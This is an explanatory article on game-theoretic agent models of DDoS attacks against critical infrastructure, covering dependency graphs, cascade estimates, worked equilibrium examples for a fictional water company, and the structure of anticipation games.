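# Game-theoretic agent models of attackers and defenders in DDoS attacks on critical infrastructure

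## DDoS attacks on infrastructure, and the basic terms of games and agent simulation

Game-theoretic agent models of DDoS attacks are computer simulations in which an attacker floods the information systems of a power grid, railway or telephone network with traffic, and a defender tries to keep those systems responding. Each side is a program that chooses its next move partly by predicting what the other will do. Researchers build these models to estimate which services an attack would take down, for how long, and which protection is worth its price, without attacking a real system.

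The models draw on two older fields, game theory and agent-based simulation. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on somebody else's decision. Agent-based simulation simulates a population of actors over time and records what happens to them.

### What a DDoS attack uses up

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic or requests to a service so that it can no longer answer its legitimate users. Most of these machines are computers, cameras, routers and other connected devices that someone has infected and controls remotely. A group of them is called a botnet. An attacker does not need to own a botnet. *Distributed denial-of-service attacks in the financial sector* (Ström, 2025), a commentary for Sweden's central bank, describes criminal services that carry out the attack for a client or give the client a control panel, so an attacker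 needs little technical skill.

Every DDoS attack consumes a limited resource, and there are three main ones. The simplest is bandwidth, the amount of data a network link can carry per second. Suppose a link has capacity C, legitimate users send L and the attacker sends A. Once L + A exceeds C, the link has to drop traffic. If it drops packets regardless of who sent them, only the fraction C / (L + A) of the legitimate traffic arrives. For example, if a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) receives 0.2 Gbps of legitimate traffic and 9.8 Gbps of attack traffic, one legitimate packet in ten arrives. The effect on users is worse than this fraction suggests, because most software slows down or fails when packets are lost.

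Connection state is the second resource. Servers and firewalls keep a table with one entry for each open connection. If new connections arrive at a rate of r per second and each entry stays for h seconds, the table holds about r × h entries. Once the table is full, the machine refuses new connections. A table of 60,000 entries with a holding time of 60 seconds fills up at 1,000 connections per second, which may use very little of the link's bandwidth.

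Attackers can also exhaust application capacity, which is the processor time, memory and database access that a server needs to handle requests. A login or a timetable search takes far more computation to answer than to send, and each request may look exactly like a customer's. The defender's remedy depends on which resource is exhausted. Adding bandwidth, for example, does not relieve a full connection table or an overloaded database.

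The damage from a DDoS attack mostly lasts as long as the flood of traffic. Ström contrasts this with ransomware, where attackers encrypt the victim's data and the system stays unusable until staff have isolated it, examined it and restored what they can. A model of a DDoS attack can therefore start by approximating the loss as the hourly cost of an outage times the number of hours it lasts.

### When a flood stops a physical service

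Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would soon endanger health, safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport, telecommunications, payments and parts of government. A flood of data can cut off the computers that valve operators and train controllers rely on, though it cannot by itself open a valve or derail a train. In *Game-based Simulation of Distributed Denial of Service (DDoS) Attack and Defense Mechanisms*, Poisel, Rybnicek and Tjoa (2013) identify this heavy dependence on information technology, along with the complicated set of services that infrastructures share, as a recurring risk across these sectors.

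On 11 October 2017, a DDoS attack hit Trafikverket, the agency that manages Sweden's rail and road traffic, through its two internet providers, according to SC Media's *DDoS attacks delay trains, stymie transportation services in Sweden*. It reportedly crashed the system that shows where trains are and tells drivers when to go and stop. The agency's email, website and road traffic maps also failed. Staff directed the trains by hand, which is slower, and trains ran late across large parts of the country. The system was working again by 7.30 in the morning, but The Local's *Trains delayed after IT glitch hits rail services*, written before anyone had confirmed an attack, warned of knock-on delays. The rule that the damage ends when the flood of traffic stops therefore holds for the computers but only roughly for the railway, because late trains continue to delay others.

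In February 2026, a DDoS attack on Deutsche Bahn, the German national rail operator, came in waves over two days and disrupted booking and travel information on its website and app (Connor, 2026, *Deutsche Bahn says cyberattack hit ticket and info systems*). The essential service continued, with trains running normally, according to *Digital services restored after cyberattack on German rail network*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

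A DDoS attack can also stop a physical service by blocking the paperwork it depends on, even when the equipment still works. Russian law requires an electronic veterinary certificate for every delivery of meat, milk or eggs, and in October 2025 a DDoS attack made the certification platform, Mercury, unavailable. Antoniuk reports in *Cyberattack on Russia's food safety agency reportedly disrupts product shipments* that two large dairy producers and a maker of baby food told a trade outlet they could not ship for several hours. The agency denied any prolonged disruption. After an earlier attack in June, producers had gone back to paper certificates, which some retailers refused to accept.

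A website outage therefore interrupts an essential service when some step in delivering the service has to wait for an answer from the flooded system and staff have no other way of taking that step. Trafikverket's staff had another way, but it was slow. Shared components make an interruption harder to judge, because an attack may disrupt organisations that were not its target. Ström recounts that several organisations had trouble at the same time when attackers flooded BankID, the login that Swedish banks and public bodies share. Modellers record which service needs which in a dependency graph.

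### How many attacks, how long, and against whom

Counts of DDoS attacks differ by a factor of thousands, depending on how they are made. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), classed 51.3% of the incidents it recorded in the EU during 2025 as DDoS attacks. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the total as 8,257 incidents, so about 4,200 were DDoS attacks. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, counted 18.2 million attacks on the network layer between July and September 2026, or about 8,200 an hour. ENISA works mainly from open sources, so it counts attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Cloudflare counts every flood that its equipment detects and discards, including those too small or brief for users to notice.

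The most-affected sectors differ accordingly between ENISA's data and Cloudflare's. In ENISA's data, public administration had 31.8% of incidents of all types, followed by business services (8.5%), transport (8%), manufacturing (6.9%) and finance (5.6%). According to Pogorelec, DDoS attacks made up 81.8% of the incidents in public administration, and multiplying the shares through puts roughly half of all recorded DDoS attacks in that sector. Many of the targets were government websites and portals, and much of the activity came from hacktivists, who have political motives and time their attacks to elections, police operations and wars. On Cloudflare's network, the most-attacked industry was media, production and publishing, and neither list has power or water near the top.

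Infrastructure is still a significant target. Ström cites Sweden's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that almost 30% of the DDoS attacks observed on Swedish addresses in September and October 2024 were against critical infrastructure. The centre defined the term broadly, however, including government agencies and universities as well as telecommunications and finance. None of these figures measures how often a flood interrupted a physical service, as in the Trafikverket case, and few such cases are documented.

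Of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare counted in the third quarter of 2026, 96% ended in under ten minutes and 98% stayed below 1 Gbps, a rate the company considers more than enough to overwhelm a server or website. But 251 attacks that quarter exceeded 1,000 Gbps, down from 805 in the previous quarter, and one attack by devices infected with Mirai, a well-known family of botnet software, lasted 49.7 hours. A short attack may also be part of a longer campaign, as the waves against Deutsche Bahn suggest, and counting each flood separately doesn't show this.

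### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

To illustrate the basic terms, suppose a water company has two services that face the internet: a portal where customers pay their bills, and a gateway that engineers use to control the pumping stations remotely. The company loses 2 units if the portal is down for an hour and 6 if the gateway is. It has filtering equipment, which discards attack traffic and passes the rest, but it can filter traffic for only one service at a time. The attacker can also flood only one service at a time, and filtering stops a flood completely.

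An agent is a simulated actor with its own state, information and decision rule. Here one agent might stand for the company's security team, which knows how much traffic each service receives and where the filter is. The decision rule determines the agent's next action from its information, for example "filter whichever service received more traffic in the last five minutes". An agent can follow such a rule without modelling an opponent.

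A player is a participant in a game, someone whose choices affect the result for the others as well; the attacker and the defender are the two players here. A payoff is the number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player, so that an hour's flood of the unfiltered gateway gives the defender a payoff of −6. In a zero-sum game one player's gain always equals the other's loss. If the attacker values each outage at exactly what it costs the company, the water company's game is zero-sum, and one table of the defender's hourly losses describes it fully:

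| | Defender filters the portal | Defender filters the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker floods the portal | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker floods the gateway | 6 | 0 |

A best response is a player's best action against a given action or strategy of the opponent. If the filter is on the gateway, the attacker's best response is to flood the portal. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. No single cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because one player always gains by switching. When the defender filters the gateway, the attacker prefers to flood the portal. The defender then prefers to filter the portal, the attacker switches to the gateway, and the cycle repeats.

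The solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the defender filters the gateway with probability q. Flooding the gateway then earns the attacker 6(1 − q) an hour on average, and flooding the portal earns 2q. The attacker will choose the larger, so the defender minimizes the loss by setting 6(1 − q) = 2q, which gives q = 3/4 and an average loss of 1.5 an hour. By the same reasoning, the attacker does best to flood the gateway with probability p such that 6p = 2(1 − p), or p = 1/4. These two strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium. The attacker floods the more valuable target only a quarter of the time because the defender usually filters it.

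In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other observes the commitment and responds. Suppose the company permanently places its filter at the gateway and the attacker finds this out. The attacker then floods the portal, and the company loses 2 units an hour. If the attacker can learn the probabilities with which the company places the filter at each location, but not where it is at the moment, the loss stays at 1.5. Letting the attacker see the filter's position therefore increases the company's loss by half a unit an hour.

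Real conflicts between attackers and defenders are rarely zero-sum. The money the company spends on filtering does not go to the attacker. A hacktivist group may also care more about publicity than about disrupting the pumps.

### Why the defender has to predict

The example can be extended to include time. The company needs 20 minutes to move the filter, and the attacker needs 5 minutes to notice that a flood has stopped working and switch to the other service. If the defender always moves the filter to the service under attack, each round lasts 25 minutes, and the flooded service is down for 20 of them. The defender loses 2 units in a round on the gateway and two-thirds of a unit in a round on the portal, which comes to 2⅔ units every 50 minutes, or 3.2 an hour. A defender who anticipates where the attacker will go next and leaves the filter on the gateway loses only 2 units an hour.

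Cloudflare's data on attack durations also suggest that timing matters, since protection that takes twenty minutes to start can't stop a ten-minute flood. Cloudflare concludes that defence has to be automatic because most attacks end before a human analyst could see the alert. This is a fair objection to the example, since there is little left to predict if every service already sits behind automatic filtering with spare capacity. But Cloudflare is describing its own product, and services on its own network. An infrastructure operator still has to decide which systems to place behind such a network, how much spare capacity to buy for the links it does not cover, and where to send the few engineers who can operate systems by hand. Those choices take weeks or months, and an attacker can probe the result.

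A single episode seldom shows whether attackers switch targets in this way. The Local's *Swedish transport agencies targeted in cyber attack* (2017) reports that, the day after the attack on Trafikverket, DDoS attacks hit the booking app and travel planner of Västtrafik, a regional transport operator, and probably the website of another national body, the Transport Agency. This could equally be one attacker switching targets or several attackers acting separately, and the article doesn't identify any attacker.

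### What a simulation and a game lend each other

The water company's game has two players, one payoff table and one moment of choice, so a few lines of algebra can solve it. An agent simulation can drop all three restrictions. It can include many different actors, such as several botnets, an internet provider, and customers who add to the flood by reloading a failed page. Each action can have its own delay, and each agent can have only local information. The provider's agent might observe the traffic on its link, for example, while the railway's agent observes only that the screens have frozen. The modeller finds the outcomes by running the simulation many times, without having to derive them in advance.

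An agent simulation can mislead if its attacker does not react to the defender. Suppose a modeller writes an attacker that always floods the gateway, since that does the most harm. With a permanent filter on the gateway, the loss is then 0 in every run. Against an attacker who reacts, the loss with the same filter is 2 an hour. The simulation's arithmetic is correct, but its attacker ignores what the defender has done. Game theory makes each side's choice depend on the other's, because a best response is defined as the best choice given what the other side does.

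Combining game theory with agent simulation takes a lot of computation. If each side of the water company's game chooses one of two services every ten minutes, it has 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of actions over two hours, and more strategies than that if its choices can depend on what it has seen. A real network has far more than two services. Any model that combines the two methods therefore has to limit how far ahead its agents look or how much they consider. Poisel and colleagues built such a model for DDoS attacks on critical infrastructure. Their simulated agents make decisions using game-theoretic elements, including anticipation games, in which two players make timed moves that act on a dependency graph.

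## Dependency graphs: what else fails when a service is flooded

A dependency graph is a directed graph whose edges run from each service to the services it needs. Modellers use it to work out which services an attack disrupts besides its target. *Network Administrator and Intruder Strategies* (Bursztein, 2008) gives the example of a company whose name servers are all under DDoS attack. Name servers translate names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Without them, nobody can reach the company's website or email server, even though both are still running. Failures in services that the attacker did not attack directly are called collateral effects.

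### Fixed edges and changing states

The nodes in Bursztein's graph are services and files. The nodes and edges stay fixed during the game, but each node has a set of true-or-false properties that can change. His example uses four: whether a service is vulnerable, whether outsiders can reach it, whether they need to reach it, and whether an attacker has compromised it.

A model of a DDoS attack must track whether a flood has exhausted each service and whether that service is available. A service is available if no flood has exhausted it and everything it needs is available. To find all the failures, the modeller starts with the flooded service, adds every service that needs it, then every service that needs one of those, and stops when a round adds nothing new. This is quick to compute because the graph's edges stay fixed. A real defender may well change them during an attack, for example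 by moving a website to another provider, so the modeller has to include such alternatives in the graph from the start.

Papers differ on which way the arrows in a dependency graph point. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) draws them from the provider to the service that depends on it, while Bursztein draws them from the dependent service to its provider. Both conventions convey the same information, but a reader who confuses them will conclude that a failed website takes down the name server, rather than the reverse.

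A dependency graph is easy to confuse with a network map, which shows which machines are connected. Two servers in the same rack may be connected by a cable without either depending on the other, and a website may depend on a payment processor on another continent that doesn't appear on the company's network map.

Attack graphs look like dependency graphs, but each step along an attack graph takes another attack, while failures spread along a dependency graph with no further effort from the attacker. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020), an edge from one asset to another means that an attacker who has compromised the first can attack the second. *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* (2023) adds entry nodes where attacks can begin,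 a single target, and a loss for each node that the attacker compromises. For example, an attacker who breaks into a customer portal may then be able to attack the customer database, but flooding the portal doesn't stop the database or give the attacker access to anything.

### A water company with four services

An invented water company, with invented costs, shows how the calculation works. It has a customer portal P, a dispatch console K from which staff control the pumps, a pumping station W and a name server D. The portal and the console both depend on the name server (P → D and K → D), and the pumping station depends on the console (W → K). An hour's outage costs 1 unit for P, 4 for K, 10 for W and nothing for D itself, since nobody uses a name server for its own sake. The attacker can flood D, K or P, but not W, which has no internet connection of its own.

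| Service flooded | Services that fail | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | 1 |
| K | K, W | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| D | D, P, K, W | 0 + 1 + 4 + 10 = 15 |

Let ℓ(v) be the hourly loss from an outage of v alone, and let F(x) contain x and every service with a path to x. Flooding x then causes an hourly loss of C(x) = Σ ℓ(v), summed over all v in F(x).

A defender who looked only at each service's own loss would protect K first and D last, although D is the most damaging target. But 14 of the 15 units lost when D fails come from K and W, and the attacker can cause that same loss by flooding K directly. Filtering only the traffic to D would therefore save the company just 1 unit an hour if the attacker then switched to K.

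The total loss from flooding several services isn't the sum of the losses from flooding each one separately. Flooding D and K together causes a loss of 15, because K and W can only fail once. While D is down, the attacker gains nothing by also flooding K, unless the defender is about to restore D.

### Spares, backups and partial failures

Every dependency in the example is hard, meaning that a service fails as soon as it loses anything it needs. If the company instead had two name servers, D1 and D2, and needed only one of them, flooding one would cause no loss and flooding both would cause a loss of 15. Arrows alone can't show whether a service needs both servers or either one, so the modeller must also attach a rule to each node. Bursztein's attacker floods *all* the name servers, which matters because a single server left running could be enough.

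A spare only helps if it can carry the load. If D1 and D2 normally answer half of the queries each, losing D1 doubles the traffic to D2, which will fail too unless it has capacity for at least twice its usual load. A spare can also share a weakness with the equipment it backs up. Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe a burst pipe at a telecommunications centre in Rome in 2004. The water cut the main power supply, stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Fiumicino Airport closed its check-in, banks and post offices had delays, and the city's power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its grid. A DDoS attack that disabled a telecommunications network could have some of the same effects.

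Other backups delay the failure. Suppose the pumping station can run for two hours on the last instructions it received. A flood of K that lasts t hours then causes damage of 4t + 10 × max(0, t − 2). The damage is 4 instead of 14 for a one-hour flood, and 22 instead of 42 for a three-hour flood. Most of the floods Cloudflare counted end within minutes, so very few would affect these pumps. A model without delays will overstate the damage from short attacks, and it may understate the damage from long ones if services take time to recover.

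*Resilience Solutions*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists three approaches: backup systems or redundant providers, workarounds, and protection of the infrastructure itself. A redundant provider changes the rule for when the dependent node fails. A workaround, such as directing trains by hand, typically reduces or delays the loss. Protection makes a node harder to flood without changing the graph.

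Stergiopoulos and colleagues add delays to the graph's edges. For each dependency, the operator estimates the maximum impact I on a scale from 1 to 9, the time step T at which the impact peaks, and whether it grows slowly, linearly or rapidly. The time scale has ten steps, from 15 minutes to more than four weeks. At step t the impact is I^(t/T) for slow growth, I × t/T for linear growth and I × log_T(t) for rapid growth. For example, if an impact of 8 takes 24 hours to develop (step 5), then after one hour (step 2) it is 2.3, 3.2 or 3.4, respectively. Most DDoS attacks end in under 15 minutes, so the scale suits blackouts and burst pipes better.

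Dependencies can also be uncertain, so the same method assigns each edge a likelihood that the failure will spread along it and multiplies these likelihoods along a chain. Suppose the portal always fails when D does, the console fails nine times out of ten, and the pumping station fails half the time when the console does. The expected loss from flooding D is then 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 9.1 an hour. The worst case is 15, in which every likelihood is 1. Stergiopoulos and colleagues assume the worst case when nobody can estimate the likelihoods, as is often the case.

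*Estimating Cascading Effects in Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures*, by Schauer, Grafenauer and colleagues, gives each node three possible states: fully operational, partly affected and failed. When a node changes state, it notifies the nodes that depend on it, and each of them changes state with some probability. In the paper's simulated port, a fire in one office stopped the server that ran the access controls, which left a gas storage area and a truck gate open to anyone. People who know the site estimate the probabilities.

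This extra detail takes computing time. A thousand simulation runs took half a second for a graph with 100 nodes and 200 edges, and 200 seconds for one with 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges. That is fast enough to advise a security officer, but a game that had to repeat the larger calculation for each of 4,000 possible sequences of moves would need about nine days. This helps explain why game models tend to keep true-or-false states.

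### Which dependencies carry the effects of a flood

Most work on infrastructure uses the four kinds of interdependency that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly set out in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). Penn State World Campus reproduces their definitions in its course material:

- **Physical:** one infrastructure needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power plant needs the railway that delivers its coal.
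- **Cyber:** an infrastructure needs information that reaches it through the information infrastructure, as a power grid does when its operators control it remotely.
- **Geographic:** one local event can disturb several infrastructures because they are close together, like a power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge.
- **Logical:** the connection works in some other way, usually through human decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, brings more holiday traffic onto the roads.

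Strictly speaking, an interdependency is a dependency that runs in both directions. CISA's *What are dependencies and why should I care?* applies the same four kinds to one-way dependencies.

The effects of a DDoS attack usually start along a cyber dependency, since the flood blocks information. Physical dependencies can then spread them, for example from a pumping station to a hospital that needs its water. Geographic proximity matters less, because a flood of data doesn't damage nearby equipment. Proximity is also awkward to represent in the graph, because a power line doesn't need the cable that shares its bridge. The modeller can solve this by making the bridge a node that both need.

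Logical dependencies are the easiest to miss. The Russian dairies' need for the Mercury platform is one, because it came from a legal requirement, and an engineer tracing pipes, power lines and data links could easily overlook it. It could also count as a cyber dependency, since a certificate is data and Rinaldi and colleagues allow a dependency to be of more than one kind.

Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts rarely include logical dependencies and tend to lump them together as "human factors". Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, say that how to quantify them is still under-explored. This gap is especially serious for models of DDoS attacks because public administration, the most frequent target in ENISA's data, issues the permits, certificates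 and declarations that other sectors need by law.

### How far failures spread

Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite failure statistics that other researchers compiled from media reports. Most of the cascades started in energy or in information and communications technology and spread to other sectors, but they rarely reached infrastructure four or five steps away. Multiplying the likelihood of each step would produce this pattern. For example, if a failure has an even chance of spreading at each step, it reaches the fifth step once in 32 times. Journalists may also miss or not report the more distant effects, so cascades could spread further than the statistics show.

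Few researchers have simulated what a DDoS attack in particular does to a network of infrastructures. In *Predicting the Effects of DDoS Attacks on a Network of Critical Infrastructures*, Hurst, Shone and Monnet simulated a city in which a power plant, a water plant, a telecommunications plant, industry, housing and businesses exchange electricity, water and data. They ran the simulation for 24 hours under normal conditions and for 24 hours while an outside source overloaded the telecommunications plant with requests. They then trained nine standard classification algorithms on 29 measurements of the city's behaviour to distinguish normal operation from the attack.

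The algorithms were right 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and two made no mistakes. But the data set had only 12 records, half of them from the attack. The published error rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each algorithm was tested on six records, so a single record would change its score by 17 percentage points. The simulation shows that a flood at one plant leaves traces in the data of a connected system, which could help an operator detect it. However, Hurst and colleagues didn't measure how much water or power the city lost, and their simulation has no attacker or defender who makes choices.

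### Putting a value on each node

The players in a game need to know how much each node is worth. Bursztein lets the modeller enter these values by hand or compute them with a recursive algorithm, inspired by the one that Google developed to rank web pages:

value(v) = 1 + Σ value(u) × w(u, v), summed over every u that needs v.

The weight w(u, v) is the percentage of all observed uses of dependencies in which u used v. Bursztein applies the algorithm to a network with three client computers, a web server, an email server and a user database. Clients 1 and 2 use the web server, with a weight of 10 each, and clients 2 and 3 use the email server, with a weight of 15 each. The web server uses the database with a weight of 20, and the email server uses it with a weight of 30. Nothing depends on the clients, so each has a value of 1. The rest follows:

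- Web server: 1 + 1 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 21
- Email server: 1 + 1 × 15 + 1 × 15 = 31
- Database: 1 + 21 × 20 + 31 × 30 = 1,351

The database's value is so high mainly because the weights are percentages. If they are written as fractions (0.1 instead of 10), the three values become 1.2, 1.3 and 1.63. The choice of unit should not matter, but it does here because each further level of the graph multiplies the value by another weight. The database is worth 64 times as much as the web server with percentages and 1.36 times as much with fractions. In one run of the game that Bursztein prints, the database provides 94% of the attacker's reward. With fractions it would have provided 19%, and the attacker might have preferred other targets.

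Even with sensible units, the values don't measure damage. Suppose the water company's staff observe that 50% of all uses are the portal looking up a name, 30% are the console doing so, and 20% are the pumping station receiving instructions from the console. The algorithm gives P and W a value of 1 each, K a value of 21 and D a value of 681. The pumping station comes joint last because nothing in the graph depends on it, even though its outage does the most damage. Frequency of use is also a poor guide to need, since an essential alarm line may carry only one message a year. Bursztein concedes that his criterion is arguable and leaves others to compare it with alternatives.

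The algorithm's values track damage more closely if each node starts from its own hourly loss instead of 1. If every hard dependency also has a weight of 1, the values are 1 for P, 10 for W, 14 for K and 15 for D, which match the costs of flooding. This method overcounts when two paths lead from one node to another. If W also needed D directly, the recursion would count W twice and value D at 25, although an hour without D would still cost 15. Bursztein's own network has two such paths, because client 2 reaches the database through both servers. Adding up the losses of the failed services, as in C(x), avoids the problem because it counts each service once.

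CISA notes that energy and communications systems often depend on each other. With circular dependencies like this, the recursion never ends, because each value requires the other. Bursztein solves this by leaving out a node's own value when the calculation returns to it, and by processing the nodes in an arbitrary order. The list of failed services can still be worked out for a circular dependency, since flooding any member brings down all the others.

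The list doesn't show how the services recover. Suppose the water company's staff can restart D only from the console K, so that D and K need each other. If a service is available when everything it needs is available, then after the flood ends both services may be up, or both may stay down while each waits for the other. The modeller has to add a way to start one without the other, such as sending an engineer to the server room, and include the time it takes.

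### How dependencies change the attacker's choice

*Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (2012) points out that Stackelberg security games, in which the defender commits first, often assume that targets are independent. The defender's loss then depends only on which target the attacker chooses and how that target is protected. Under this assumption, the water company's name server would be worth nothing to either side.

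*Game Theory for Secure Critical Interdependent Gas-Power-Water Infrastructure* (Ferdowsi, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much an attacker gains by attacking through other sectors. Its simulation has two electricity, two gas and two water subsystems, with 12 state variables that an attacker can alter: the phase angles and speeds of four generators, and the pressures in two gas stores and two water tanks. The attacker alters up to five at once, choosing from 1,585 combinations. The defender divides a limited number of data connections among the six subsystems. If a subsystem gets m connections in a period of T seconds, an attack on it goes unnoticed for T/m seconds. The attacker's gain, and the defender's loss, is the change in the cost of generating electricity up to the moment the attack is noticed.

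In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, an attacker who could alter gas and water states gained 35% more than one who could alter only the power system. In one case, the attacker had an 87% probability of choosing a combination of three gas and water states and only two electrical ones. A defender who monitored only the power system lost about 30% more than one who monitored all three systems. Giving the defender 40% more connections cut the attacker's expected gain by 36%. If damage built up at a constant rate, faster detection would have cut that gain by only 29%, so the extra reduction is probably due to damage accelerating during an attack.

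Ferdowsi and colleagues also compared the equilibrium with an equal split of the connections. According to the body of the paper, the expected loss is 35% higher with the equal split, which means it is 26% lower at the equilibrium. According to the abstract, however, it is 35% lower at the equilibrium.

These percentages don't apply to DDoS attacks, because the simulated attacker changes physical states, which a flood can't do by itself. But a DDoS attacker who wants to disrupt the power supply has the same incentive to look for the weakest point in anything the supply depends on, and a defender who guards only the power company's systems will miss some of those points. Detection in this model also relies on data connections. A flood that halved the connections to a subsystem would double the time that another attack there went unnoticed, though the model doesn't include floods.

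*Attack-defense game modeling framework from a vulnerability perspective to protect critical infrastructure* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) models cascades that spread through overload in a standard test grid with 57 nodes. When a node fails, its lines fail too, and the electricity takes other routes. Any line whose new load exceeds α times its original load then trips, and the process repeats until no line is overloaded. The damage is the share of demand that the grid can no longer supply. At α = 1.5, losing node 14 does more damage than losing node 15, even though node 14 has fewer connections, lies on fewer routes and handles less power in the intact grid, so a ranking based on those measures would put the two in the wrong order.

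In the game, each side divides a budget among five critical nodes. The defender moves first, and the attacker sees the defender's allocation before choosing its own. If the attacker spends *a* on a node and the defender spends *d*, the attack succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). Wu and colleagues found that the attacker generally does better when both sides choose the critical nodes by simulating cascades than when both choose them by position in the intact grid. A defender who ranks nodes by position will therefore tend to underestimate the attacker.

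Wu and colleagues also report that more spare capacity doesn't always help the defender. With equal budgets, the attacker's payoff, adjusted for attitudes to risk, fell from 0.832 at α = 1.1 to 0.652 at α = 1.7, then rose to 0.773 at α = 2. They attribute this to changes in which nodes are critical and how much damage their loss does. The search method may also be partly responsible. In the solution for α = 2, the defender spends nothing on node 1, while the attacker spends 38% of the budget there. By the formula above, the attacker could take an undefended node by spending any amount, so it could almost certainly have done better by spending most of that money elsewhere. In that case, the solution is not a true equilibrium, and the rise at high capacities is weak evidence that spare capacity can hurt the defender.

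A dependency graph with fixed edges can't represent overload cascades, because which component fails next depends on how much load each one is carrying. The same applies to the two name servers that share their queries. A modeller can approximate the effect with a rule such as "D2 fails if D1 has failed and traffic is above a certain level", but has to know in advance where overloads could occur.

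### When each owner protects only its own node

All of these games have one defender who cares about the whole system. In practice, the water company may rent its name server, D, from another firm. Suppose filtering the traffic to D costs 3 units an hour. The water company would save up to 15 by paying for it, but the firm that owns D loses nothing when D fails, so it has no reason to pay for filtering unless its contract includes penalties for downtime.

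Owners who act separately can do badly even without dependencies. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, 2015) calculates the price of anarchy, which compares the outcome when each defender looks after its own interests with the best outcome they could achieve together. In the simpler models, where targets are independent, it grows in proportion to the number of defenders, without limit, probably because protecting one target sends the attacker to somebody else's. Abdallah and colleagues add that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, which on some attack graphs is enough to make defenders invest in the wrong places.

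*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) models a network of sites whose owners each decide whether to pay for protection. The attacker can attack one site directly, and the attack may spread to a neighbouring site. If protection costs less than the expected loss from a direct attack, and the attacker expects to gain from attacking, the game has no equilibrium in which every player acts predictably. As in the game with a single filter, one side would always gain by changing its choice.

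The mixed-strategy equilibrium has a surprising property. Consider the case in which protection stops direct attacks but not those that arrive from a neighbour. Among the sites that sometimes invest, the probability of investing is

1 − (v + c) / (expected loss at the site + expected loss it passes on),

where c is the attacker's cost of attacking the site and v is the attacker's net gain at equilibrium. If v + c is 2, a site with an expected loss of 4 invests half the time. If it would also pass on an expected loss of 6 to its neighbours, it invests 80% of the time. The owner doesn't care about the neighbours at all. But the extra damage makes the site more attractive to the attacker, and the owner has to protect it more often to keep the attacker from always choosing it.

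This reassuring result didn't hold in one of Chan and colleagues' own experiments, which ran the game on a map of the internet with 27,106 networks as the sites. This time, protection also blocked nearly all attacks from neighbours. With one fixed set of costs, they found two equilibria, and no site invested in protection in either. The risk to each site was probably too low to justify the cost. A site with no neighbours to pass an attack on to finds protection worthwhile only if its chance of a direct attack exceeds about 1 in 900. The attacker, who can make only one attack, spread most of the probability over roughly 1,000 sites, which kept the risk to each below that level. With randomly varied costs, many sites did invest.

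Owners would be less relaxed about a botnet that can flood many targets at once. The model also assumes that a site is unharmed when it passes an attack on to another site, as when an airline transfers a suitcase with a bomb in it to another airline's plane. But when a flood takes down a name server, everything that depends on it fails too.

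## Timed moves and attack paths: the structure of an anticipation game

The dependency graph shows that flooding the water company's name server, D, costs 15 units an hour. How long the outage lasts and whether the defender can prevent it depend on how fast each side acts, which the graph doesn't show. Bursztein and Jean Goubault-Larrecq introduced anticipation games in 2007 to model this timing. In these games, each action takes time, and an action that finishes first can make the opponent's action fail.

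According to *Extending anticipation games with location penalty and timeline*, a modeller defines a game by specifying an initial state and one set of timed rules for each player. The possible attack paths follow from the rules, so the modeller doesn't have to list them in advance.

### A network layer and a game layer

The lower layer of an anticipation game describes the network at one moment. It consists of the fixed dependency graph and a set of properties that are currently true or false for each service. A state assigns true or false to every property of every service. Suppose the water company's model records three properties for each of its four services: whether outsiders can reach it, whether a filter protects it, and whether a flood has exhausted it. These twelve values allow 2¹² = 4,096 states.

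The upper layer describes how the players get from one state to another. In his doctoral thesis, *Anticipation games*, Bursztein (2008) defines this layer as a timed game automaton, a system of positions and transitions with clocks. Each position records the state of the network and the action, if any, that each player has under way. One clock measures the total time, and each player has another that starts when that player launches an action. The state of the network changes only when an action is complete.

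The two players can act at the same time, but each can have only one action under way. This is a strong restriction for DDoS attacks, since a botnet may be able to flood several services at once. The modeller can represent simultaneous floods by writing a separate rule for each combination of targets, but this makes the game larger.

Keeping the layers apart makes the rules reusable. When somebody discovers a new vulnerability, the modeller changes one value in the state and reruns the analysis with the same rules. An auditor could also apply one set of rules to several companies' networks.

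### The parts of a timed rule

A timed rule has the form

F —(Δ, p, a, c)→ P

where the symbols have these meanings:

- **F** is the precondition, which the target service must meet.
- **Δ** is the duration, the shortest time in which the player can complete the action.
- **p** is the player who owns the rule.
- **a** is the name of the action.
- **c** is its cost, which Bursztein added in 2008.
- **P** is the effect, a list of properties that become true or false for the target.

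For example, Bursztein gives the attacker the rule

Vuln ∧ Public —(30, attacker, Compromise, 500)→ Compr.

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If a service is vulnerable and outsiders can reach it, the attacker can compromise it in 30 units of time at a cost of 500. The rule doesn't name a service, so it applies to every service that meets the precondition, in a network of any size.

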